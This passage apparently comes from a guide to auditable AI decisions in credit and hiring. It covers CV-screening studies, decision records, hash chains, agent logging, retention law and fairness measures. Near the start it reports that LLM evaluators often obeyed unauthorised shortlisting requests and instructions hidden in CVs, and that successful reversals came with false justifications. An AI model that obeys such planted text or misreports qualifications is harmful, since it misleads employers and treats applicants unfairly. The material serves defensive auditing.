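The order of the CVs also affected the result in the last two formats, choosing between two CVs and ranking four. When the stronger of two CVs came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time. An employer that compares CVs in pairs should run each comparison in both orders and treat a disagreement as a tie.

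Roy and colleagues summarise the effect of names as "little or no bias", which seems to understate the effect in one of the models. They found no significant overall difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. But in a separate test with names common among US ethnic groups, Nemotron's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons. Individual scores could also vary widely, as when GPT-OSS gave the same weakened CV 55 points under one surname and 78 under another.

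The study also tested attempts to influence the evaluator. When colleagues without the authority to waive a requirement asked for a candidate to be shortlisted, the models complied 65% of the time. Explicit permission rules cut this to 6%, and to about 1% when the request was also marked as separate from the system's instructions. Some candidates hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. The best protections reduced compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%, but Nemotron kept following them even when the software marked the whole CV as untrusted. An employer should therefore enforce permissions in ordinary software as well as in the prompt.

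Roy and colleagues also checked whether these attempts made the stated reasons inconsistent with the decision or the CV. Of 2,191 attempts to reverse a decision, 93 succeeded, and all 93 introduced an error into the justification, such as marking a missing qualification as met. Only eight of the 2,098 failed attempts did so. A justification for shortlisting an unqualified candidate almost has to contain a false claim, so comparing each claimed qualification with the CV should catch most such reversals.

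The "right" answers in this study are partly debatable, because human experts agreed with the intended order of the CVs in only about 80% of 186 judgements. Since the candidates were artificial, the results also can't show which format would pick people who go on to do the job well.

### Questions about a supplier's model

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned the AI Act's design requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. They worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff and focused on recruitment systems built on another company's LLM.

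One question is which features of a candidate the company assumes will predict job performance. As evidence, developers could provide their prompts, along with tests that remove one feature of a CV at a time and measure the change in score. Another question is what could go wrong if the supplier's model fails or changes. Developers could show that they have version control, a fallback system and alerts for unusual outputs. Another question is what recruiters see when they try to understand a score.

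The toolkit is long, and Punzi and colleagues leave testing it with users to future work. But it shows that the company building the recruitment system, which is responsible for the system's compliance, may not have the information to prove it. The LLM's supplier must give regulators detailed documentation of the model's design and training, but only has to give its customers part of it. The AI Act relies on contracts to fill the gap. According to Punzi and colleagues, the EU's AI Office has not yet published the voluntary contract terms that the Act encourages it to develop.

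A company buying an LLM should therefore ask for a fixed model version and enough notice of any change to repeat its tests before the change takes effect. The tests on edited CVs don't require the supplier's secrets, so the company can run them even on a closed model.

### Three designs and one job application

Suppose the fictional lender is hiring a backend engineer and wants experience of backend work, SQL (a database language) and automated testing. An applicant's CV lists four years of building payment services and says "wrote PostgreSQL queries for monthly reports". It doesn't mention testing. The lender could use an LLM in three ways:

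| Design | What the LLM returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts for a scoring rule | Backend work: 4 years. SQL: yes, with the sentence about PostgreSQL. Testing: not found. | The lender's rule gives 40 + 30 + 0 = 70 points, and 70 is enough for an interview |
| Score against a fixed rubric | Backend work: 3 out of 4. SQL: 3 out of 4. Testing: 1 out of 4. | The total is 7, and 7 is enough for an interview |
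| Recommend directly | "Interview. Strong backend experience and solid engineering practices." | Interview |

When the LLM only extracts facts, the scoring rule can be as readable as the lender's scorecard. The rule here gives 10 points per year of backend work, up to 40, and 30 points each for SQL and testing. If the LLM doesn't recognise PostgreSQL as a form of SQL, the applicant scores 40 points and is rejected, but a reviewer can find the mistake in one line of the output. Software can check that every quoted sentence appears in the CV. The lender can also measure the error rate against a few hundred hand-labelled CVs. It should count missing qualifications separately, because MiniMax often overlooked them.

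Extraction makes scoring less flexible. Somebody has to choose which facts to extract and how to weight them, so an applicant who learned the same skills by maintaining well-known free software might get no points for it.

With a rubric, the LLM can give credit for that experience, because it judges how well the CV fits a written description of each grade. But quoting the CV can't settle whether someone's SQL skills deserve a 2 or a 3. This applicant is also right at the cut-off, so if the LLM scores testing as 1 in 14 of 20 runs and 0 in the other six, whether the applicant gets an interview depends on chance. The lender could use the median of several runs, or have a person look at any application whose result changes between runs.

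The direct recommendation is the easiest option to build but the hardest to defend. The CV contains no evidence of "solid engineering practices", and nobody can tell from the text whether that phrase affected the result. To find out whether the database experience mattered, the lender would have to delete the sentence about PostgreSQL and run both versions many times, then do the same for every other detail that might have mattered.

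Extraction is therefore the best choice when the lender owes people accurate reasons, as it does when it refuses credit. An LLM could read an applicant's payslip and pass a monthly income of $6,500 to the scorecard, and a reviewer could check the figure against the payslip. A rubric suits skills that require judgement, if a person reads the applications near the cut-off. Direct recommendations are safest as a second opinion, for example to flag rejected CVs that a recruiter should read again. Roy and colleagues point out that the format alone doesn't determine how much power the model has. A lender can still reject people automatically by feeding extracted facts into a rule that nobody reviews.

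## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

When an applicant complains or sues, the lender may have to account for a decision it made months or years earlier. By then it may have a new scorecard, a different cut-off and newer data about the applicant. It can still reconstruct the decision if it kept a decision record, which contains everything needed to rerun it and check the result.

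### One refusal, field by field

Suppose the refused applicant applies in March 2027 and the lender uses its scorecard. The record would look like this:

| Field | What the lender stores |
|---|---|
| Identifier and times | Application 1671; received 2 March 2027, 10:14; scored 10:15; notice sent 3 March, 09:00 |
| Inputs as received | Card balances $9,200; card limits $10,000; monthly debt payments $2,925; monthly income $6,500; missed payments 0 |
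| Data sources | Credit report of 2 March, with its reference number; February payslip for the income |
| Inputs as transformed | Utilisation 92% (bin: over 80%); debt-to-income ratio 45% (over 40%); missed payments (none); income (over $6,000) |
| Versions | Scorecard 3.2; data preparation code 8.1; cut-off policy 5 |
| Rules applied | Identity check passed; minimum age passed; no rule ended the application |
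| Score | 545 − 20 − 8 + 13 + 5 = 535 points, a 16% risk of default |
| Cut-off and outcome | 551 points needed; refused |
| Explanation and baseline | Utilisation 23 points below average, debt-to-income ratio 9 below; averages of all past borrowers, as calculated for scorecard 3.2 |
| Reviewer actions | None before the decision |
| Notice | A copy of the text, with its two reasons |

The lender needs to record the inputs both as it received them and as its software transformed them, so that someone can confirm that the software calculated 92% from the balances and limits, and can check the bin "over 80%" against the credit report. The rules field is useful even when the applicant passed every rule, because it shows that the refusal came from the scorecard, so the reasons on the notice have to come from there too.

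Regulation B requires less than this. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision and the reasons for it. If a computer makes the decision using only the items entered into it, the lender can keep just those items. The lender also doesn't need to keep a copy of the notice if it can regenerate the contents promptly. The rule doesn't expressly mention model versions or cut-offs for ordinary applications, though it requires lenders to keep the selection criteria behind prescreened offers. A lender could therefore follow the rule's wording and still be unable to show why 535 points led to a refusal.

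Later events should go into new entries, leaving the original ones unchanged. If the applicant asks for a human review, the August 2026 draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law would require a record of who the reviewer was, their authority and training, when they worked on the case, and what evidence they had. The record would also have to show whether they had access to information about the system's limitations and principal factors, what they decided, and their written justification.

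### Replaying the decision

To replay the refusal, an analyst loads scorecard 3.2 and cut-off policy 5 and enters the inputs as received. The software should calculate 92% and 45%, then 535 points, then a refusal, then the shortfalls of 23 and 9 points behind the two reasons. If a number differs from the record, the analyst can start looking for the cause at the first difference.

A replay can give the wrong result if the record doesn't identify the cut-off used. Suppose the lender raises its interest rates in June and starts accepting applicants with a default risk of up to 20%, which lowers the cut-off to 528 points. In July an analyst replays the March decision with the current cut-off because the record doesn't identify the old one. The score is again 535, but the software approves the loan, so the original refusal looks like a mistake. The analyst might recover the old cut-off from other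 decisions made that day. If the lender automatically refused someone with 550 points and approved someone with 551, the cut-off was 551. But a wider gap would leave the exact cut-off uncertain, and human overrides could make the estimate wrong.

An overwritten input is harder to recover from. Suppose the record only points to the applicant's entry in a customer database, and the applicant pays down their cards in April. The database now shows 70% utilisation, so the replay returns 555 points and an approval. Nobody can tell from this result whether the lender made an error in March or is now using different data.

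If a company implements the record that Chandrasekaran proposes literally, it will store an identifier for the input, the model's name and version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final outcome, but not the input itself. To reconstruct a decision, the company would also have to keep the data behind each identifier unchanged.

The proposal handles thresholds better. Its model gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "to be decided". A separate policy picks the most probable answer if at least one answer reaches its own threshold, and otherwise defers the case. Operators can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

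But the thresholds alone don't always determine the outcome. Suppose the model gives an applicant 50% for "yes", 35% for "no" and 15% for "to be decided", and the respective thresholds are 60%, 30% and 50%. The published formula allows a decision because "no" reaches its threshold, then selects "yes" as the most probable answer, even though "yes" missed its own threshold. A programmer could easily assume that the chosen answer must reach its own threshold and write a system that defers in this case. The lender therefore has to store the code that applies the thresholds as well as their values.

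For a scorecard, a replay should match the original result exactly. For boosted trees, the lender should also store the software library's version and decide in advance how much rounding error it will accept. For a language model, whose answers can vary between runs, the lender should store the output as well as the full input. An analyst can then check the stored output against the source document and replay the remaining steps.

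The lender can test its records before anyone complains by replaying a random sample of old decisions. If 300 replays all match the original results, the lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records would fail. The lender can also use replay for planning, by rerunning last year's applications with a new cut-off to see whose results change.

### What to keep beside the records

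Replaying a decision can't show whether scorecard 3.2 was any good. Evidence about the scorecard's quality applies to every decision it made, so the lender can store that evidence once and link it to each record by version number.

This evidence includes a description of the training data, covering where the 20,000 past loans came from, which dates they cover, and which loans the lender excluded and why. It also includes the validation results, ideally with the code and data needed to rerun them. Chandrasekaran also recommends keeping results for a range of thresholds. The lender would record the approvals and defaults expected at cut-offs of, say, 8%, 10% and 12%, so that an outsider can see what the lender gave up by choosing 10%.

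A change log records what changed between versions and why. An entry might read: "Version 3.2, 14 January 2027. Worst utilisation bin now starts at 80% instead of 85%. Reason: higher defaults between 80% and 85% in 2026 loans. Validated by the risk team, approved by the chief risk officer." To show that someone reviewed the evidence before approving the change, the entry should also name the approver and the test results they saw.

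Much of this can go in a model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes a model's intended uses, limitations and performance, including performance for different groups. A model card is a good starting point for a validator or a new employee, but it can't replace decision records because it contains nothing about individual applicants. If the lender updates the card without keeping old versions, it can't be used to reconstruct a decision from two years ago.

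The EU AI Act requires more extensive technical documentation for high-risk systems. Under the July 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, small and medium-sized companies can provide it on a simplified form, which regulators' assessment bodies must accept.

### Showing that nobody changed a record

An outsider also needs to know that the lender didn't edit the record after the complaint arrived. A common safeguard is a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous record's hash.

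Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version is easy to follow by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the applicant's score, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Starting from 100, three records give:

| Record | Score | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | 100 × 31 + 572 = 3,672 | 681 |
| 2 (the refused applicant) | 535 | 681 × 31 + 535 = 21,646 | 709 |
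| 3 | 558 | 709 × 31 + 558 = 22,537 | 603 |

Suppose an employee later adds a missed payment to record 2, so that the applicant's score drops to 502 and the refusal looks less borderline. The hash of record 2 is now 676 instead of 709. If the employee replaces the stored 709 with 676, the hash of record 3 comes out as 577 instead of the stored 603. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

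Someone who controls the whole log can easily change a record and recalculate every later hash, so the lender should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 603 in March, a log whose hash at that point is 577 can't be the original. The toy hash function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could soon find a false record with the right hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, which makes such a search infeasible.

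*Auditable Agents* ranks logs on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and digitally signed. A digital signature lets outsiders check who issued a record without relying on the issuer's system. But a lender that holds the signing key could rewrite its log and sign the new version, so it should still deposit hashes with someone else. It should also record which hash and signature methods it used, so that it can protect old records again if one becomes unsafe.

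A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If an employee misread a payslip and typed $5,600 instead of $6,500, the chain will preserve the wrong income. An auditor could find the error only by comparing the entry with the payslip.

The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the lender never recorded the refused applicant, record 3 would follow record 1 with a hash of 732, and the chain would pass every check. To find omissions, the lender has to compare the log with a count from another source. It could number applications as soon as they arrive, or match the log to the credit bureau's invoices. If the bureau billed the lender for 10,000 reports and the log contains 9,996 applications, the lender has four cases to explain.

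### What cryptography adds to an explanation

Kareem and Çeliktaş want signed records to cover both the decision and the lender's explanation for a difference between groups. In their proposal, Causal Evidentiary Governance, a lender publishes its assumptions before launch as a diagram of what influences what, with, for example, an arrow from income to repayment. The lender marks each path from a characteristic such as sex to the decision as allowed or forbidden. Each decision then gets a signed packet with the inputs, the prediction, the influence of each path, a counterfactual explanation, and a hash of the published diagram.

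The packets' hashes go into a Merkle tree, which combines them in groups, then combines the results, until one hash covers the whole batch. An auditor can then check that a packet belongs to the batch without downloading all the others. Kareem and Çeliktaş combine 32 hashes at a time and say each check needs about three hashes for 10,000 records. This looks like an undercount, because three is the number of levels, and in a standard tree the auditor needs the other hashes in the group at each level, up to about 70 in total. A tree that combined two at a time would need 14. Either way, the hashes take up a couple of kilobytes at most, so the error doesn't make the design less practical. The prototype processed about 4,120 packets a second, so the lender's packets for a whole year would take under three seconds.

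The proposal's weak point is the diagram. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated a lender that discriminated directly by sex and approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. With the right diagram, their measure found that the forbidden path changed the decision for 43.0% of applicants. When they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, the figure fell to 1.2%, the same as in a simulation with no discrimination. Every signature would still have been valid, and the signed evidence would have given no sign of a problem, even though the gap between the two approval rates needed explaining.

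Most of the evidence also comes from artificial applicants, and the design assumes that the company issuing the packets is honest. Kareem and Çeliktaş suggest verifiable computation as a future remedy for this reliance on honesty. It would let a lender prove that a particular model produced a score, but not that the inputs were true. For now, a signed hash chain, deposited hashes and regular replays would give the lender most of the benefit with much less work.

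### When an agent takes many steps

A scorecard makes one calculation, but an AI agent might read the payslip, order the credit report, run the scorecard, draft the notice, ask an employee to approve it, and then send it. If the agent's request for a credit report times out and it uses an old one from January instead, a record of only the inputs and the final score wouldn't show why it used the old report.

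*Auditable Agents* lists five properties that an agent's log needs. The table applies them to this refusal:

| Property | Question | A log that can't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent request, and what did it receive? | Lists a call to the credit bureau but not the reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | Did any step fail, or need a retry or approval? | Leaves out the timeout |
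| Policy checkability | Did an employee approve the refusal before the agent sent it? | Has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what chose the January report? | Names the tool that opened the file but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the log? | Is a database table that staff can edit |

If the log has no field for approvals, the question about the employee's approval cannot be answered from it, however many other events it contains. The paper treats "undecidable" as a third possible result alongside compliance and violation. Before launch, the lender can write down each rule the agent must follow and confirm that the log has every field needed to check whether the agent followed it.

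Companies can address missing evidence at three stages, which the paper calls detect, enforce and recover. Before launch, they can scan the agent's code for actions that leave no log entry, though a scan can't show what the agent will do. While the agent runs, software can intercept each action, then allow it, block it or hold it for an employee to review, and record the result. Afterwards, investigators can reconstruct what happened from the surviving evidence, but they can't recover a field that nobody stored.

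The paper reports measurements for each stage, including a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. An agent that passes unchecked text to its tools is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, although these figures don't directly measure missing logs.

For the second stage, the researchers tested software that checks an agent's actions before they happen. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, including the time to write a signed, hash-chained record. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep logs. False alarms are a bigger problem, because the software wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. If the lender's agent took ten actions for each of 10,000 applications, the same rate would produce about 1,200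 false alarms a year.

In the third test, the researchers assumed that the usual logs were missing and had agents leave a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words. An investigator with the right key could use this pattern to identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the tokens to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The alternatives scored at most 4.2%, but even the method's higher score is far too low to establish reliably which agent was responsible for a refusal.

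The researchers built all three tools themselves and haven't yet audited a working system from start to finish. The evidence is therefore enough to show that detailed logging is practical, but not that it would let an auditor reach the right verdict. The paper also proposes an "Auditability Card", based on model cards, with one question for each property and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A lender buying an agent could send these questions to suppliers. According to the paper's sample card for the software that blocked the attacks, that software has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

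### How long to keep records

Minimum retention periods vary widely. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The Colorado General Assembly chose three years, counted from the decision for companies that use these systems and from the record's creation for developers. Since October 2025, California employers have had to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Proskauer explains that this includes data about individual applicants and data reflecting decisions or outcomes.

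The AI Act's minimum is much shorter. Under Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives a detailed list of log fields only for certain biometric systems, so providers of credit or hiring systems have to work out which events would help people identify risks and monitor the system.

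| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Information used, notice, reasons and the applicant's written complaints | 25 months after notification; usually 12 for business credit |
| AI Act, logs | Automatic event logs under the company's control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it |
| AI Act, documentation | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
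| Colorado, deployers | Records needed to show compliance | Three years after the decision |
| Colorado, developers | Version identifiers, change logs, documentation and update notices | Three years after the record's creation |
| California, employers | Employment records, including automated-decision data | Four years |

For the refused applicant, Regulation B's retention period ends on 3 April 2029 and Colorado's on 2 March 2030, so a lender covered by both should keep the record until the later date. If the lender learns that a regulator is investigating it for a violation of Regulation B, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the Act, it must keep the relevant records until the matter is over.

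Colorado's retention periods start at different times for suppliers and lenders, so a supplier could delete documentation that a lender still needs. Suppose a supplier documents a model in January 2027 and the lender uses it until December 2028. The lender needs evidence about its last decisions until December 2031, but the supplier could delete the documentation in January 2030. The lender should keep its own copy or require the supplier to keep one for longer. It should also keep each version of its own models until the retention period ends for the last decision made with that version.

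### Deleting data without breaking the log

These retention periods seem to conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to collect only the personal data they need, delete it when they no longer need it, and in many cases erase it on request. These duties still apply under the AI Act, whose amended Article 2 (EUR-Lex) confirms that data protection law covers personal data processed under the Act. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict but leaves the solution to future work.

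The lender can avoid much of the conflict by deciding what data it needs before it starts collecting. The decision record contains about a dozen facts about the applicant, and the lender has no reason to add browsing history or a full year of bank transactions if the scorecard never used them. It can store names and addresses separately under a random identifier, so an analyst can replay the decision without knowing whose it was.

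The right to erasure also has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep under EU or national law or needs for legal claims. If a rejected applicant asks the lender to delete everything, the lender can delete marketing data immediately, restrict access to the decision record, and tell the applicant when it will delete the rest. It can't use the exceptions to keep everything indefinitely. An EU lender can't rely on Colorado's three years, so it should choose a period based on its own legal duties and how long applicants have to bring a claim.

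Colorado's August draft would require companies to correct the data in their existing systems and rerun the decision on request. After correcting a figure, the lender should use the new one but keep the old one in the decision record, marked as wrong and with restricted access, so that an analyst can replay both the original decision and the corrected one. Overwriting the old figure would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

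The lender eventually has to delete the record, which would break a hash chain like the one above because checking each link requires the applicant's score. The lender can avoid this by hashing each record separately and building the chain from those hashes. If it then deletes record 2 but keeps its hash, the rest of the chain will still pass every check.

Someone who knew most of the applicant's details could still use the leftover hash to work out the applicant's income, by trying different values until the hash matched. To prevent this, the lender should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, store that number only with the record, and delete both together, including from backups. It should log the deletion date and the rule that required it, so that an auditor can distinguish a scheduled deletion from a missing record.

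## Measuring and reducing unequal outcomes between groups

The lender's decision records show that it approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. Under US law, such a gap could be illegal as disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes more of one group, without a good enough business reason. The lender's model doesn't use applicants' group membership, so the lender is more likely to be accused of disparate impact.

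### Credit law after July 2026

For nearly fifty years, a neutral lending practice could be illegal under Regulation B because of its effects alone, unless it met a legitimate business need which, in the words of the official commentary, "cannot reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". A new CFPB rule removed this "effects test" on 21 July 2026. *12 CFR Part 1002*, on the CFPB's website, now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Using a neutral input such as a postcode can still be illegal, but only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

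The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau reads this phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the bureau contrasts this wording with that of the housing and age discrimination laws. The bureau also raises a constitutional concern, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, that liability for effects may push lenders into racial balancing. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, a 2026 post on the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, defends the change as "thoughtful and disciplined".

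The National Consumer Law Center disagrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established the disparate impact test, and that a Senate report said so. Regulators under presidents of both parties then applied the test for decades, and Congress amended the Act repeatedly without rejecting it.

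The CFPB seems to have the better textual argument. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover effects "when their text refers to the consequences of actions", and the credit law has no obvious phrase like that. But the Court also gave weight to the fact that Congress had left a settled interpretation in place, which helps the critics. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so judges will decide this themselves. Housing groups have sued in Washington, DC, to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

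The Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. For ordinary personal loans, the more immediate risk therefore comes from the states. On the day the rule came out, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still be unlawful in New York. Greenberg Traurig, whose clients include lenders, advises them to keep monitoring. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

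### Housing, hiring and Europe

Mortgages and other loans secured by a home or used to improve one also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the 2015 decision interpreted. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed removing its own regulation on disparate impact. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the protection will survive in the statute but become harder to enforce, because courts would have to work out the details case by case.

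Disparate impact rules are more secure in employment law, because Congress wrote the burdens of proof into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can't repeal that law, but it can withdraw its own guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Employers can still face private lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court gave preliminary approval for older job applicants across the US to sue together over screening software. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) cites the case as a reason to make such systems auditable.

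The EU bans indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Companies there have had more trouble getting the data to test for it because the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the Act's high-risk duties, also extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, with safeguards. A European lender that buys its model from a supplier therefore has a clearer legal basis for checking its own decisions for bias. Comparing outcomes for men and women never needed this permission, since sex isn't sensitive data under the GDPR.

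### How big is the lender's gap?

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the lender's is 45/60, or 0.75. The usual benchmark is the "four-fifths rule" in the EEOC's guidelines, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule is a guideline for hiring and not a legal threshold for credit, but it's a convenient place to start. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing group A's approvals, the lender would have to approve 1,920 people from group B instead of 1,800.

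The ratio takes no account of sample size. Suppose a small employer considers 20 applicants from each group and picks 12 from one and 9 from the other. The rates are again 60% and 45%, but a standard test of the difference gives

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.95

where 0.525 is the selection rate for both groups together. The p-value is about 0.34, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such samples even if both groups had the same chance. One more person from the second group would raise the ratio to 0.83, so a single decision separates passing from failing. With the lender's 10,000 applicants, z is about 14.7, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

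At a very large company, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 59%, z is about 4.6, so the difference is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference serious. The lender should report both the ratio and the test result.

Comparisons between groups should cover refusal rates as well as acceptance rates. If an insurer accepts 99% of applicants from one group and 95% from another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but the insurer refuses applicants from the second group five times as often.

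None of these figures includes people who never applied. If the lender advertised only where few members of group B live, it might receive a handful of well-qualified applications from them and have an excellent impact ratio. The CFPB's new rule makes this easier to miss, because its ban on discouraging applicants now covers only words and images, not the choice of where to advertise or open a branch. To check for this problem, a lender should compare its applicants with the population it could serve.

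### Three kinds of equality, and why they conflict

A gap in approvals doesn't show whether the model is treating anyone wrongly. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness, most of them versions of these:

| Definition | What it requires of the lender |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The same share of each group gets a loan |
| Equal error rates | Among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same share of each group; among people who would default, it approves the same share of each |
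| Calibration within groups | Among people with a 16% score, about 16% default in each group |

The conflict between them became famous through COMPAS, the reoffending score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the score had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both could be right, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), because the error rates are tied together by an identity:

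false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of a group that defaults (or reoffends). Precision is the share of flagged people who default, the miss rate is the share of defaulters the system does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of repayers it flags. If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ.

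Take a separate example, unrelated to the lender's figures, with 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 0.5 and a miss rate of 0.4:

| | Default rate 10% | Default rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Repayers flagged by mistake | 60 | 120 |
| All repayers | 900 | 800 |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 15% |

Half of the people flagged in each group will default, so a flag means the same thing in both. But a reliable borrower in the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the first. To lower the second group's false alarm rate to 6.7% while keeping the precision at 0.5, the system would have to miss 73% of that group's defaulters instead of 40%.

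Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It holds unless the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly, and a lender cannot count on either.

So the lender has to choose, and its data limit the options. It can always compute selection rates, but it can't compute error rates for its current applicants because nobody knows which of the 4,600 people it refused would have repaid. It can check calibration among the people it approved, which matters most just below the cut-off. Suppose 400 borrowers from group B had scores between 8% and 10%, with an average of 9%. About 36 should default. If only 22 do, the shortfall is about 2.4 standard errors, and the model is probably overstating group B's risk. In that case, some people refused for scoring just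 above the cut-off should have been approved, and the lender is losing good customers. I would put calibration ahead of the other measures, because correcting a calibration error needs no compromise between fairness and profit.

### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

All of these measures require the lender to know who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about race and sex, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders to ask, apart from exceptions such as some self-tests. The 2026 rule left those provisions alone. Lenders therefore estimate race, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

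P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are (0.6 × 4) / (0.4 × 1), or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

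The simplest way to use the estimate is to assign everyone to their most likely group, but the mistakes can hide a gap. Suppose 80% of the people the lender labels as group B really belong to it, and 90% of those it labels as group A belong to that. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the lender will measure these approval rates:

- labelled B: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%
- labelled A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%

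The measured impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths guideline, although the true ratio is 0.75.

In practice, BISG's mistakes are often related to who gets a loan. The people it classifies most confidently tend to live in segregated areas, where incomes may be lower than in the rest of their group. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues used location to estimate the race of mortgage applicants whose true race was on file, then compared the results. Assigning people to a group once their probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. Their alternative, which counts an applicant with an 86% probability of being in group B as 0.86 of a person in group B and 0.14 of a person in group A, tended to understate the gap.

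A lender could calculate both and treat the results as a rough range. If that range spans an important threshold, the lender needs better data, for example from a self-test in which applicants volunteer their race. Estimates of this kind are good enough for comparing thousands of people, but not for deciding anything about one person, who has a 14% chance of being in the other group.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

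The lender's model never receives an applicant's group, but other inputs can stand in for it. Suppose six traits are each 1.5 times as common in group B as in group A, and are unrelated to one another within each group. A randomly chosen applicant has a 40% chance of being in group B. Having one of the traits raises that chance only to 50%, so no single trait looks suspicious. For an applicant with all six, the odds are (4,000 / 6,000) × 1.5⁶, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

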